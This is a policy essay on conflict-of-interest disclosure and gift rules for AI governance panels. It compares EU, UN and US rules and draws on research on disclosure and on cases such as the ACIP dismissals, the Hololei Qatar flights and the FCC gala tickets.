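### From open databases to closed committees

Tucker and colleagues placed other international bodies on a range from open to closed disclosure. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is at the open end and puts individual declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is at the closed end. It keeps individual disclosures confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

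The EU's AI panel is among the more open bodies, though somewhat less open than the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Besides keeping a database, EMA requires experts to renew their declarations every year and after any change. The AI panel's rules rely on experts to notice changes themselves. A yearly reminder would take little effort and could catch changes that experts forget, such as stock options that have vested since their last declaration.

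The UN's AI panel is among the bodies that keep disclosures private, and its written rules offer less protection against conflicts of interest than those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for not having one. Its scientists' disclosure forms are private, but a committee with a defined role reads them, while the resolution that created the AI panel names no such committee.

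A body can publish its members' disclosure forms without assessing them, but that leaves the checking to journalists and rivals, who mostly look for scandal. If a committee reviews the forms privately instead, its review may lead to better decisions about who should draft a chapter, but the public can't tell whether it did. If the UN decides that full publication would put off good candidates, it could keep the financial amounts private and publish only its reviewers' conclusions: which members have relevant interests, what kind of interests they are, and which parts of the report those members stayed out of.

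### One member's interests under four sets of rules

Suppose Marta, a computer scientist, joins an AI governance board. She owns 3% of a private AI start-up, a holding worth about $400,000, and has $60,000 in a venture fund spread evenly over 20 AI companies. Her husband works at a large AI laboratory and owns $2 million of its shares. Her university pays her salary, but an AI company gave the university the money for her post.

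| Interest | US public form (278e) | US confidential form (450) | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up shares | Company's name, and a value of $250,001 to $500,000 | Nothing | Company's name, but not necessarily an amount | Nothing |
| Venture fund | Fund's name and value band, and usually the 20 companies | Nothing | Fund's name | Nothing |
| Husband's job and shares | Laboratory's name, and shares worth "over $1,000,000" | Nothing | Both, if Marta thinks they could seem to undermine her independence | Nothing |
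| University post | University's name and her salary | Nothing | University's name and the company's support for it | University's name, in her biography |

The US public form is much better on Marta's investments but worse on her university post. The university counts as the source of her income, and she doesn't have to explain where it got the money. The EU form covers that money through its question about research support. To understand Marta's position, a board would need both sets of questions.

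The Form 450 column shows only what the public would learn. Marta's agency would see the names of the start-up, the fund, the laboratory and the university, and would probably ask about most of them. The UN may do something similar, since she would have to disclose all conflicts there too.

Marta might also fail the EU's eligibility test. Investors in a private start-up often sign a shareholders' agreement to which the company is a party, and Article 10(2) rules out contracts with a provider if those contracts could affect an expert's independence. If her start-up offers an AI system, a strict official could exclude her for her 3% stake in the company. The official could not use the same ground to exclude someone who had invested more in a listed AI company, because buying shares on an exchange creates no such agreement. The Commission could avoid this odd result by returning to the draft's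 rule on financial interests, at least for direct holdings.

### What a complete form can still hide

Marta could answer every question truthfully and the public could still misjudge her, partly because the value bands are wide. Thompson recommends measuring a holding against normal earnings. For a professor who earns $200,000, a holding in the $1 million to $5 million band could be worth anywhere from five to twenty-five years' salary. US filers may report a spouse's own assets simply as over $1 million, so her husband's $2 million would look the same as $200 million. Bands also go out of date quickly for private AI companies, whose value can multiply between yearly reports.

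Thresholds also leave gaps. An EU expert could own €9,000 of shares in each of ten AI companies, €90,000 in all, without having to list any of them under the question on investments. An honest expert would mention them under the general question at the end, but only if they saw a problem.

The forms make it hard to tell when someone sold shares. New US appointees do not fill in the part of the public form that covers trades, so shares they sold shortly before taking office may appear only as a source of income, without a date. The EU form covers only current investments, so it omits any shares a candidate sold before applying. The date can matter a lot, because careful people sell their shares when they are appointed, but a sale made a week before a damaging safety finding becomes public is a reason to ask what the seller knew.

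Funds can obscure what a member owns. US filers don't have to list the holdings of a large, diversified fund, which is reasonable because a member has little to gain from distorting a safety report to help one. They normally do have to list the holdings of a venture fund that invests only in AI, but the $1,000 threshold applies to the filer's own share of each company. Marta's $60,000 is spread over 20 companies, or $3,000 each, so she lists them. If it were spread over 100 companies, her share of each would be $600, and she wouldn't have to name any of them on the public form unless it had produced income.

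Consultants and lawyers can sometimes withhold the names of clients. US appointees have to name anyone who paid them more than $5,000 in a year for their services, unless the law keeps the relationship confidential. *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties* (Johnson, Roberts and Shaw, 2026) found at least a dozen Trump appointees who had declined to identify former clients. There are good reasons for legal secrecy, but an AI adviser's unnamed client could be the company under discussion. The EU's form makes no such exception, and the Commission rejects applications with incomplete forms, so a lawyer who can't name an AI client would probably have to stay off the panel. That seems the better rule when other lawyers are available.

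Conflicts involving an employer's donors are harder to deal with. ICCL argued that AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence enforcers indirectly. Its claim that the Commission would find it impossible to manage the resulting conflicts is too strong. The EU's question about research support covers a company's grant to an expert's institute, but not money that passes from a company's founder to a foundation and then to a second institute that pays the expert's travel. Tracing every such chain would be a mistake, because so much AI research has some technology money behind it that everyone's form would list the same companies. It would be more useful for experts to state what share of their institute's budget comes from each large donor.

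A statement that an official has sold their interests in a company does not show whether they still have other ties to it. Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, founded the private equity firm Cerberus and filed paperwork stating that he had sold his interests in it. Johnson and colleagues reported that his ethics records allow him to keep using Cerberus for tax and accounting services and health cover, possibly indefinitely. He oversees the office in charge of a planned missile shield, and at least four companies that Cerberus owns have won contracts for it.

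### The labour of using the filings

Johnson and colleagues' example comes from a large set of public records that were not much use one at a time. ProPublica's journalists spent more than a year gathering the disclosures of Trump's appointees. In March 2026 they released nearly 3,200 records on more than 1,500 officials in a database that anyone can search by person or holding.

The main advance is that people can search for officials by what they own. A single filing shows what one official owns, but a reporter working on chip exports needs to know which officials own Nvidia stock. Until someone turns the forms into data, the reporter has to read them all to find out. The conversion is imperfect (on Hassett's page, one of the jobs is "Consultant/Publi c Speaker"), so ProPublica links each page to the original document.

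The company names in a filing mean little to a reader who doesn't know the companies, and a holding reveals a possible conflict only when someone compares it with the official's decisions. ProPublica's journalists did this for Todd Blanche, who owned at least $159,000 in cryptocurrency assets when he shut down investigations into crypto companies. Readers could not have learned about the investigations from his filing alone.

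The same exercise would be much quicker for an AI board. One person could read the EU panel's 60 declarations in a few days and build a table of experts and companies, or the Commission could publish one itself. In Washington, Michael Kratsios files the public form because he is a Senate-confirmed official, so a database like ProPublica's can include his holdings. The White House released waivers for David Sacks, his co-chair on the president's science council, which is partly how the public knows that Sacks held AI investments. Most of the other members probably file Form 450, which is confidential, so journalists cannot make their disclosures searchable.

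## What disclosure changes in behaviour and trust

Nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency*. The argument for disclosure has four premises: members declare their interests truthfully, someone reads the declarations, readers then discount the members' advice by about the right amount, and members, knowing that others will read their forms, behave better or give up the interest that causes the conflict.

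Disclosure can work even if some of these premises are false. If a member sells shares in an AI company to avoid the embarrassment of listing them, it doesn't matter whether readers know how to discount a shareholder's advice. The evidence that disclosure changes what people are willing to accept is much better than the evidence that it helps readers. Almost all of it comes from laboratory experiments, American doctors and the committees that advise the US government on vaccines.

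### Filling in the forms and reading them

An audit by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General covered 246 members of 17 committees that advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2007. The report, *CDC's Ethics Program for Special Government Employees on Federal Advisory Committees* (2009), found that the CDC had approved disclosure forms for 212 of the members, and that 205 of those forms, or 97%, had at least one omission.

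Most of the omissions were minor. On 190 forms, the member had not followed the instructions, for example by putting an interest in the wrong section. On 167, the member had left out relevant information that appeared in their CV or another document on file. An NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public (2025) concluded that most of the problems were paperwork errors.

The audit provides little evidence about members' honesty. A member who wanted to hide a consulting job would probably leave it off the CV sent to the same office, and the inspectors could not have caught the omission because they only compared documents within each file.

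The audit is much more informative about whether the forms were read properly. The inspectors found that 136 of the 212 members (64%) had a potential conflict that the CDC had failed to identify or resolve before approving the form. This may overstate the problem, since the inspectors counted a conflict as unidentified if the CDC had no record of discussing it, and some reviewers may have noticed conflicts without recording them. Still, 13% of members took part in meetings without a current approved form, and 3% voted on matters barred by their waivers. The CDC accepted all seven of the inspectors' recommendations, including one to ask members about research grants, which the form did not cover.

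Members of the public face other obstacles when they read declarations. Pham-Kanter (2014) argued in *Act II of the Sunshine Act* that many preconditions must hold before patients can effectively penalise doctors for taking company money. Publication also gives companies a reason to underreport payments or direct money to people the law doesn't cover.

### Whether readers discount enough

The best-known experiment on disclosure used jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used it to argue, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that disclosure can make advice more biased while recipients correct too little for the bias. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the design in detail.

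The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. They earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

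| Average per jar (true value $18.16) | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the suggestions of conflicted advisers by $4, but it widened the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses by only about $2.50. Estimators therefore made larger errors and earned somewhat less than they would have without disclosure. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated strategically, expecting estimators to discount their advice, and may also have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

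The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice raised the average towards the truth even though individual guesses were further off. This is a weakness of the experiment, because an estimator who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the right answer.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when the estimator did not know about the conflict and $255,394 when they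 had to disclose it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later found, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), that disclosure backfires when people discount the advice too little to offset the extra bias.

One reason people discount badly is that a number influences them even when they distrust its source. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect. Someone reading an AI panel's opinion has a harder task than these students, because if three panel members own shares in the company under review, the reader has no obvious way to decide whether to adjust the panel's estimate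 of a risk by a tenth or by half.

Cain and colleagues found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped. A board could similarly publish a short assessment from members without a stake next to the full opinion.

These experiments probably exaggerate how badly disclosure works on a real board. The advisers were anonymous, and the experimenters paid them to mislead people they would never meet. Experts on a public panel sign their opinions, and colleagues can challenge their reasoning. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledged that laboratory results disagree and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to reduce the perverse effects. But they argued that experiments favourable to disclosure are often unrealistic too, because they make it too clear that the adviser is lying on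 purpose. A professor may sincerely believe that a sponsor's models are safe, and readers can't tell from the disclosure how much the money contributed to that belief.

Feedback may not help AI boards much either. The coin estimators learned the true value of each of the last three jars, but their guesses did not improve, although three rounds is very little practice. People who rely on a panel's warning about an AI model might wait years to learn whether it was right.

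### When advisers can refuse the conflict

The coin and house advisers could not get rid of their conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested what happens when advisers can. An adviser knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The person receiving the advice saw only a small corner of the grid and had to estimate the number, earning $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the truth. A conflicted adviser could earn $10, but only if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high.

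The first experiment, with 97 pairs, gave advisers no choice, and disclosure backfired again. Advisers overstated the number of dots by an average of 29 when the conflict stayed secret and 92 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised reported less trust after disclosure, but their estimates were still worse.

The second experiment, with 101 pairs, let advisers choose between the conflicted payment and one that rewarded accuracy. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers took the conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose their choice. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. In the third experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers, and compulsory disclosure reduced the share accepting the conflict from 39% to 16%. The share fell to 23% when advisers could choose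 whether to disclose but the other person would find out if they had chosen not to.

In the third experiment, advisers who kept their conflicts overstated the number by about 145 dots whether or not disclosure was compulsory. The whole benefit came from advisers who gave up their conflicts, so a board should expect disclosure to help mainly with interests that members can drop. An AI expert can easily turn down a consulting contract or a paid speech. Selling shares in a private start-up may be much harder, and nobody can undo a former job or expect a spouse to resign. The first dot experiment is a better guide to interests like these, so a board needs another remedy for them.

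Advisers who announced that they had no conflict earned more trust than those who announced one. Outside the laboratory, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a paper on the perverse effects of disclosure, cites a survey in which patients who believed that doctors accept industry gifts trusted them less. An AI board full of people with industry ties will therefore probably lose some trust if it publishes those ties. That isn't necessarily a failure, since the public may have trusted the board too much before.

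### Doctors and politicians

The US Physician Payments Sunshine Act requires drug and device companies to report almost all their payments to doctors. Companies began recording payments under it in August 2013, and the government put the data online in September 2014. Massachusetts had introduced its own disclosure rules in 2009. Researchers have used this difference in timing to compare doctors newly subject to disclosure with others.

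The Massachusetts rules changed what doctors prescribed. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties on either side of the state's border and found that prescriptions fell in Massachusetts for all three types of drug studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* followed 5,730 doctors in five states over four years. After the rules took effect, Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for brand-name drugs than doctors elsewhere, and the fall was concentrated among those who had prescribed them heavily.

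The fall began before Massachusetts released any data, so patients and journalists reading about the payments cannot have started it. Some doctors probably changed their behaviour to avoid looking biased. This resembles what Sah and Loewenstein saw in the laboratory and supports the view that disclosure mainly changes the behaviour of the people who have to disclose.

But people who want to look unbiased can overcorrect. Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017) quoted Manchanda as worrying that prescriptions for cheap generic drugs had fallen too, which could mean some patients were not getting drugs they needed. An AI expert assessing a former employer could make the same mistake.

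The federal law had a mixed effect on payments. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied four large drug companies and compared neighbouring states with Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws. The number of doctors receiving company-paid meals in the neighbouring states fell by almost 900 a year relative to each of those two. Payments for travel showed no clear change in the main analysis. The study covered very few states, so its estimates are rough.

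Rhee, Stanic and Ross (2020), in *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons*, compared orthopaedic surgeons with surgeons in other specialties. A 2007 legal settlement had already exposed payments to many orthopaedic surgeons. From 2014 to 2017, the typical number of payments to other surgeons rose by 9% relative to the orthopaedic group, while the typical value fell by 9%. Research payments showed no such change. Companies may have spread their money more thinly, and many small payments aren't obviously safer than a few larger ones.

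Putting the data online may have added little. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) examined $100 million in payments to 50,000 doctors for 16 brands of diabetes drug. Publication had no significant effect on the average payment, and payments may even have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily. In 2021 the law expanded to cover nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of generic drugs in their prescriptions then rose by only 0.23 percentage points relative to doctors' prescriptions. Generics already made up about 85% of the total, which left less room for improvement.

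This evidence suggests that disclosure can lead people to drop small favours and sometimes to change their decisions, but not reliably. An AI board should probably expect a smaller effect than the one found in Massachusetts, because a panel member may influence an opinion through a few remarks that nobody records, whereas researchers can count a doctor's prescriptions and compare them with a colleague's.

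Confidential disclosure is harder to study because the sunshine laws make the payments public. The main comparison is *Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010), which covers disclosure rules in 175 countries. Public disclosure was associated with better government and less corruption, but disclosure only to parliament was not. Richer and more democratic countries with a free press also disclose more, so this correlation does not show that publication reduced corruption. It still gives some reason to doubt that confidential disclosure deters anyone by itself.

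### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines, and most US insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends. Its members declare conflicts at every meeting, so it is one of the few expert committees whose reported interests researchers can follow over decades.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) calculated the share of voting members who reported a financial conflict at each meeting. The yearly average fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Research funding was the most common kind of conflict. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of members at a typical meeting have reported personal income from vaccine companies, such as consulting fees or shares. On a similar committee at the FDA, the share reporting conflicts fell from 11.1% to below 4%, where it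 has stayed since 2010.

In March 2025 the CDC published a searchable database of conflict-of-interest declarations made since 2000 by members of ACIP, its vaccine advisory committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had recently become health secretary. Think Global Health, in an article critical of Kennedy, counted 212 declarations by 30 people. More than a third concerned company grants to a member's institution, often for other people's research. One member had stayed out of decisions on cholera vaccines because a company funded other laboratories at his university. Only one of the 17 people then serving on the committee appeared in the database. She had recused herself from decisions on vaccines whose trials she had run.

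Kennedy dismissed all 17 committee members on 9 June 2025. He wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and approved almost any vaccine put before it. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers very low*, he called for a "clean sweep" to restore public confidence in vaccine science. His evidence was the 2009 audit and a 2000 report by the Republican staff of a House committee. According to the 2000 report, four of the eight members who voted on guidelines for Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine, had financial ties to companies developing rival vaccines. The manufacturer later withdrew Rotashield because it caused a rare bowel blockage in infants.

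The House report raised a fair question about the 1990s committee. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.’s Flawed Justifications for ‘Clean Sweep’ of CDC Vaccine Advisory Panel* (2025) pointed out that ACIP's rules then covered only licensed vaccines, and that some members may not have known about the companies' projects. Critics of Kennedy's argument also doubted that someone with a stake in a rival product would want to recommend Rotashield. That objection isn't conclusive, because recommending rotavirus vaccination for infants could also create a market for later vaccines. But the vote came 27 years before the dismissals, and ACIP withdrew its recommendation after the safety problem emerged.

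The 97% figure came from the 2009 audit, and Kennedy described it inconsistently. At his confirmation hearing in January, he said that 97% of ACIP's members had conflicts. He later wrote, correctly, in the *Wall Street Journal* that 97% of the forms had omissions, but the next day he told reporters that Congress had found undisclosed conflicts among 97% of ACIP's members. The inspectors, who were not from Congress, counted omissions on forms from 17 committees and gave no separate figure for ACIP. A member who owned no shares but put a university salary in the wrong box would have been counted in the 97%. Kanter and colleagues instead linked Kennedy's claim to the 2000 House report, but that report was about a single vaccine.

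Kennedy's critics have sometimes made the audit sound milder than it was. The CDC had missed or left unresolved potential conflicts for 64% of members, which is more serious than the 97% figure, and the inspectors concluded that the agency had "a systemic lack of oversight". Those findings would have been a good reason to reform the CDC's ethics office in 2009, but they aren't evidence about the people on ACIP in 2025. FactCheck.org asked HHS to identify the dismissed members' problematic conflicts and got no reply.

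The fall from 42.8% to 5.0% is strong evidence against the claim that conflicts on ACIP had persisted at high levels, but it does not prove that disclosure reduced them. Members were already declaring their interests in 2000, when the rate was highest, and the public database appeared only after the fall. Other things also changed during this period. Congress capped conflicts on the FDA's committees in 2007, public scrutiny of industry ties increased, and agencies could choose members with fewer ties. ACIP's eligibility rules also became strict, and by 2022 they barred members from working for a vaccine manufacturer and, in general, from consulting for one. Kanter and colleagues had no comparable committee without disclosure, so they could not separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of these other changes.

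The figures also measure what members reported, which may differ from what they owned. If members had become less candid, the rate would have fallen without any change in their finances. The rate could also be overstated. USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* notes that ACIP members may have declared ties that the government did not count as conflicts. Kanter and colleagues added that official definitions may have broadened over time, in which case the true fall was larger than the figures show.

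Some of the members appointed after the dismissals had outside interests. Three of the eight replacements Kennedy announced on 11 June had filed court statements against vaccine manufacturers, and two of those three had been paid for it. Around that time, the CDC's disclosure list covered only two of the eight, according to *Radical Transparency or Spin?*, an article from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health.

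Outsiders could check Kennedy's claims against ACIP's long record of disclosures, but that record did not protect the members from the claims. An AI panel would be more exposed to such claims, because far more than 5% of AI experts have worked for an AI company or taken money from one. Someone who wanted to discredit the EU's Scientific Panel could count every declared grant and former job and announce that most of its members have conflicts. The Commission could make such a count less misleading by publishing its own assessment beside each declaration.

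## Gifts, travel and hospitality

Disclosure seems to work best on interests that people can easily give up, and gifts are the easiest because a member can refuse them. Gift rules therefore go further than rules on shares or past jobs. They usually ban most gifts from companies with business before the body, allow a few small ones, and require officials to report larger ones allowed under an exception.

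### What counts as a gift

*Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a gift to a federal employee as almost anything with a monetary value, including favours, discounts, entertainment, hospitality and loans. Coffee and doughnuts don't count unless they are part of a meal. An official may keep a glass paperweight shaped like a drug company's pill, but not a $25 music player with a media company's logo, because the player is useful for something other than display.

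Anything an official buys at market value is not a gift, and neither is pay for work. A salary pays for a continuing job and a fee pays for a single task, so disclosure forms treat both as income. A research grant pays for a project and usually goes to a university. A donation to an institution may not be tied to a project, and a member who works there benefits only indirectly. The label decides which rule applies, so people have a reason to choose it carefully. If a company pays a board member $50,000 for a half-hour talk that other experts would give for $5,000, most of that fee is effectively a gift.

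The US rules restrict gifts from a "prohibited source", meaning anyone who seeks action from the official's agency, does business with it, conducts activities it regulates, or has interests that the official's work could substantially affect. Nvidia would be a prohibited source for an adviser to the Commerce Department, which licenses chip exports. The rules also restrict gifts from anyone else who gives because of the official's position, such as an opera guild that offers season tickets to the whole cabinet. They also cover gifts to a relative if the official knows about the gift and goes along with it. Relatives here include siblings, whom the EU panel's definition of close family omits.

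### Limits and exceptions

| | US federal employees | European Commission staff |
|---|---|---|
| Small gifts | Up to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source | Permission needed from €50 to €150, and refused above €150 |
| Cash | Not allowed as a small gift | Never allowed |
| Free tickets to events | Allowed for some large professional gatherings, with written permission | Count as gifts |
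| Travel to a work meeting | The agency may accept it from an outside host | Allowed only from certain governments, international bodies and universities |

eCFR's *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts* gives examples that rule out several ways around the $20 limit. All of a company's employees count as one source, so four of them cannot each use a separate $50 allowance. Six contractors cannot put in $20 each to buy an official a $120 clock. If a regulated company invites an official and their spouse to a play, with tickets at $30 each, the official must pay the full $60, not just the excess over $20. Refusing a permitted gift is, in the regulation's words, "never inappropriate and frequently prudent".

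The exception for personal friendship depends on the history of the relationship and on who pays. A bank regulator who is dating a bank's accountant may go to a basketball game with tickets the bank gave everyone in the accountant's division. An official at the Federal Trade Commission may not play in a golf tournament with three friendly lawyers if their firm pays the entry fee. Many AI researchers in government and industry studied or worked together, so asking who paid will often be more useful than asking whether they are really friends.

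Officials can also accept free entry to a "widely attended gathering", such as an industry conference. The event must attract many people with diverse views and give them a chance to exchange ideas. The agency must find, in writing, that its interest in sending the official outweighs the risk of improper influence. If someone other than the event's sponsor pays, the event must draw more than 100 people and the free entry must be worth no more than a set ceiling, which was $480 until the Office of Government Ethics announced an increase in November 2026. This exception covers entry but not flights or hotels. A separate law lets an agency accept travel for official meetings as a gift to the agency.

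All of these rules apply to special government employees, who make up most federal advisory committees. A further exception, which matters much more to them than to full-time officials, lets them accept meals, travel and other benefits that come from their outside work, if it is clear that nobody offered the benefits because of the government post. The regulation's example is a consultant on an Army environmental committee that meets six times a year. The consultant may accept a $50 dinner from a client that is also an Army contractor, unless the client wants to talk about the committee's work.

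The European limits come from staff guidelines, which the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with third parties* summarises. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel on AI are outside experts, so these limits don't automatically bind them. But an expensive trip paid for by an AI company would presumably belong in their declarations of interests.

### Why anyone regulates a cheap lunch

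A gift's price is an imperfect guide to how obliged the recipient will feel. A meal with a company also gives it an hour of a board member's attention, which its critics may not get. A fixed limit avoids arguments over whether a particular lunch influenced a particular member.

The best-known evidence concerns American doctors. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared the 2013 prescriptions of 279,669 doctors with the payments that companies reported making to them in the last five months of that year. The doctors received 63,524 payments connected with the four heavily promoted brand-name drugs in the study. Meals made up 95% of the payments, and their average value was under $20.

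Doctors who received a single meal were more likely than others to prescribe the promoted drug over its alternatives. The odds were 18% higher for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 52% higher for olmesartan and 70% higher for nebivolol (both treat high blood pressure), and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing more than $20, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

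These figures don't show that the meals caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives have good reason to visit doctors who already like their product, and many of the prescriptions in the data came before the first recorded meal. The meals also came with sales talk, which may have persuaded doctors on its own. The Massachusetts studies are better evidence of cause because they followed doctors through a rule change, but they tested the effect of disclosure rather than the effect of meals.

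There isn't enough evidence to conclude that one free meal doubles an AI adviser's sympathy for a company, but strict limits on small gifts don't need very strong evidence because they have so little downside. A ban on free lunches only requires the board to buy some lunches, whereas excluding everyone with industry funding may deprive it of much of its expertise.

### The flights to Doha

Henrik Hololei became head of the European Commission's transport department in 2015 and took nine free business-class trips on Qatar Airways between then and 2021. He took six of them while his department was negotiating an aviation agreement with Qatar that gave Qatari airlines landing rights in the EU. According to *There's no such thing as a free business class lunch* (van Hulten, 2023), the Qatari government or a group with links to Qatar paid for four of the trips, and an association of Arab airlines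 paid for one so that Hololei could attend its annual meeting in Doha.

Commission staff had to declare outside contributions on their internal travel forms, and these declarations eventually exposed the flights. The Irish Times' *EU ombudsman investigates flights paid for by Qatar* (2023) reported that Politico had uncovered them through freedom of information requests. But the forms did not stop Hololei from travelling, because directors-general could approve their own trips, and he himself decided that he had no conflict of interest.

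Directors-general must publish details of their meetings with outside organisations within two weeks. Some of the Qatar trips were missing from these public records, according to the European Ombudsman's *Closing Note on how the European Commission deals with the provision by* (2023).

The Commission first defended Hololei by saying that he had not been on the negotiating team. Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, replied that the public might not draw this distinction, since he was ultimately responsible for the talks as director-general. Her answer is convincing because the negotiators worked in Hololei's department. The Commission also stressed that outsiders contributed to only 1.5% of its overseas trips, but this is not very reassuring if its most senior staff took some of those trips.

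Eight days after the first news report, the Commission changed its rules. Companies and most non-EU governments can no longer pay for staff travel, and a director-general now needs approval from the head of a commissioner's private office. Van Hulten wanted the Commission's secretary-general to give this approval instead, so that one office would apply the rules consistently. Hololei moved to a senior adviser's post in April 2023, at his own request, according to Euronews (2023).

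O'Reilly then inspected 28 files on paid trips by senior staff between January 2021 and March 2023. Almost all of them contained a standard declaration that there was no harmful conflict of interest, but none explained why. Several did not record what the outside party had paid for or how much it was worth. The new rules would have forbidden the contributions in all 28 cases. The European Ombudsman's *Commission implements measures on staff work trips paid for by third parties* (2025) announced that the Commission has since agreed to record who pays for each trip, what it costs and how it assessed any conflict of interest.

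The Commission dismissed Hololei in January 2026, almost three years after the story broke. The dismissal was effective from 16 February, according to Agence Europe's *EU institution dismisses Henrik Hololei following disciplinary proceedings* (2026). In 2023 the Commission had said that the trips followed the rules of the time, but after a disciplinary procedure it found that he had broken them. Besides the flights, the procedure covered other matters, including a possible disclosure of confidential documents. Estonian World's *The EU dismisses Estonian senior official Henrik Hololei after Qatar gifts probe* quotes Hololei as saying he was disappointed but accepted the decision. European prosecutors were still investigating whether anyone had traded confidential negotiating positions for gifts.

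### The gala tickets

In July 2025 Olivia Trusty, a member of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), voted to approve an $8 billion merger between Paramount and Skydance Media. Paramount owns the television network CBS, which the FCC regulates. That December Trusty and a guest used tickets from Paramount to attend the Kennedy Center honors gala, which CBS sponsors. She valued the tickets at more than $12,000 on her disclosure form. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, who had also voted for the merger, sat in a private box with Paramount's chief executive.

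The tickets came too late to influence Trusty's vote on the Skydance merger, though a company can also reward an official for a past decision. Hours after the gala, Paramount announced a hostile bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which led to a merger agreement that also needs the FCC's approval.

ProPublica reviewed ten years of the disclosure forms and found that seven of the ten commissioners who had served since 2016, including appointees of both parties, had accepted gala tickets from CBS or its parent company. The tickets were worth more than $260,000 in all. Nathan Simington, one of the three who had not accepted any, said the event "wasn't my cup of tea". The commissioners knew that anyone could request their forms but still accepted tickets year after year, perhaps because for most of that time nobody outside the agency seemed to be tallying them.

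An FCC spokesperson replied that the agency's ethics officers had cleared such invitations for years, under presidents of both parties. An unnamed official told ProPublica that the officers had treated the gala as a widely attended gathering. This defence is weak because the Office of Government Ethics had advised in 2007 that performing arts events don't qualify, even with a reception attached, and in 2009 that federal employees could not accept free Kennedy Center tickets from outside donors. The FCC did not produce the written authorisations that the exception requires.

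Paramount described the invitations as a decades-old CBS practice that included officials from both parties. Trusty and Carr did not respond to ProPublica. Anna Gomez, the third current commissioner, had attended in 2023 and 2024 and said she had followed the agency's advice. She then voted against the Skydance merger and turned down the 2025 invitation over concerns about press independence. Walter Shaub, a former head of the Office of Government Ethics, thought Gomez still had a conflict when she voted, and Thompson's definition supports that view.

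Carr's form may also have undervalued his tickets. He reported $12,390 for two, but ProPublica later reported that box seats like his sold for $125,000 each. The federal regulation includes an example about an FCC employee in a company's box at a baseball game. If the tickets have no face value, the employee must use the price of the most expensive tickets on public sale. By that method, Carr's two seats might have been worth $250,000. If the tickets had a printed price, the lower figure could be correct, because tickets are normally valued at face value. Carr did not explain the difference. The FCC certified his form on 22 June but did not release it until more than a month after ProPublica asked for it.

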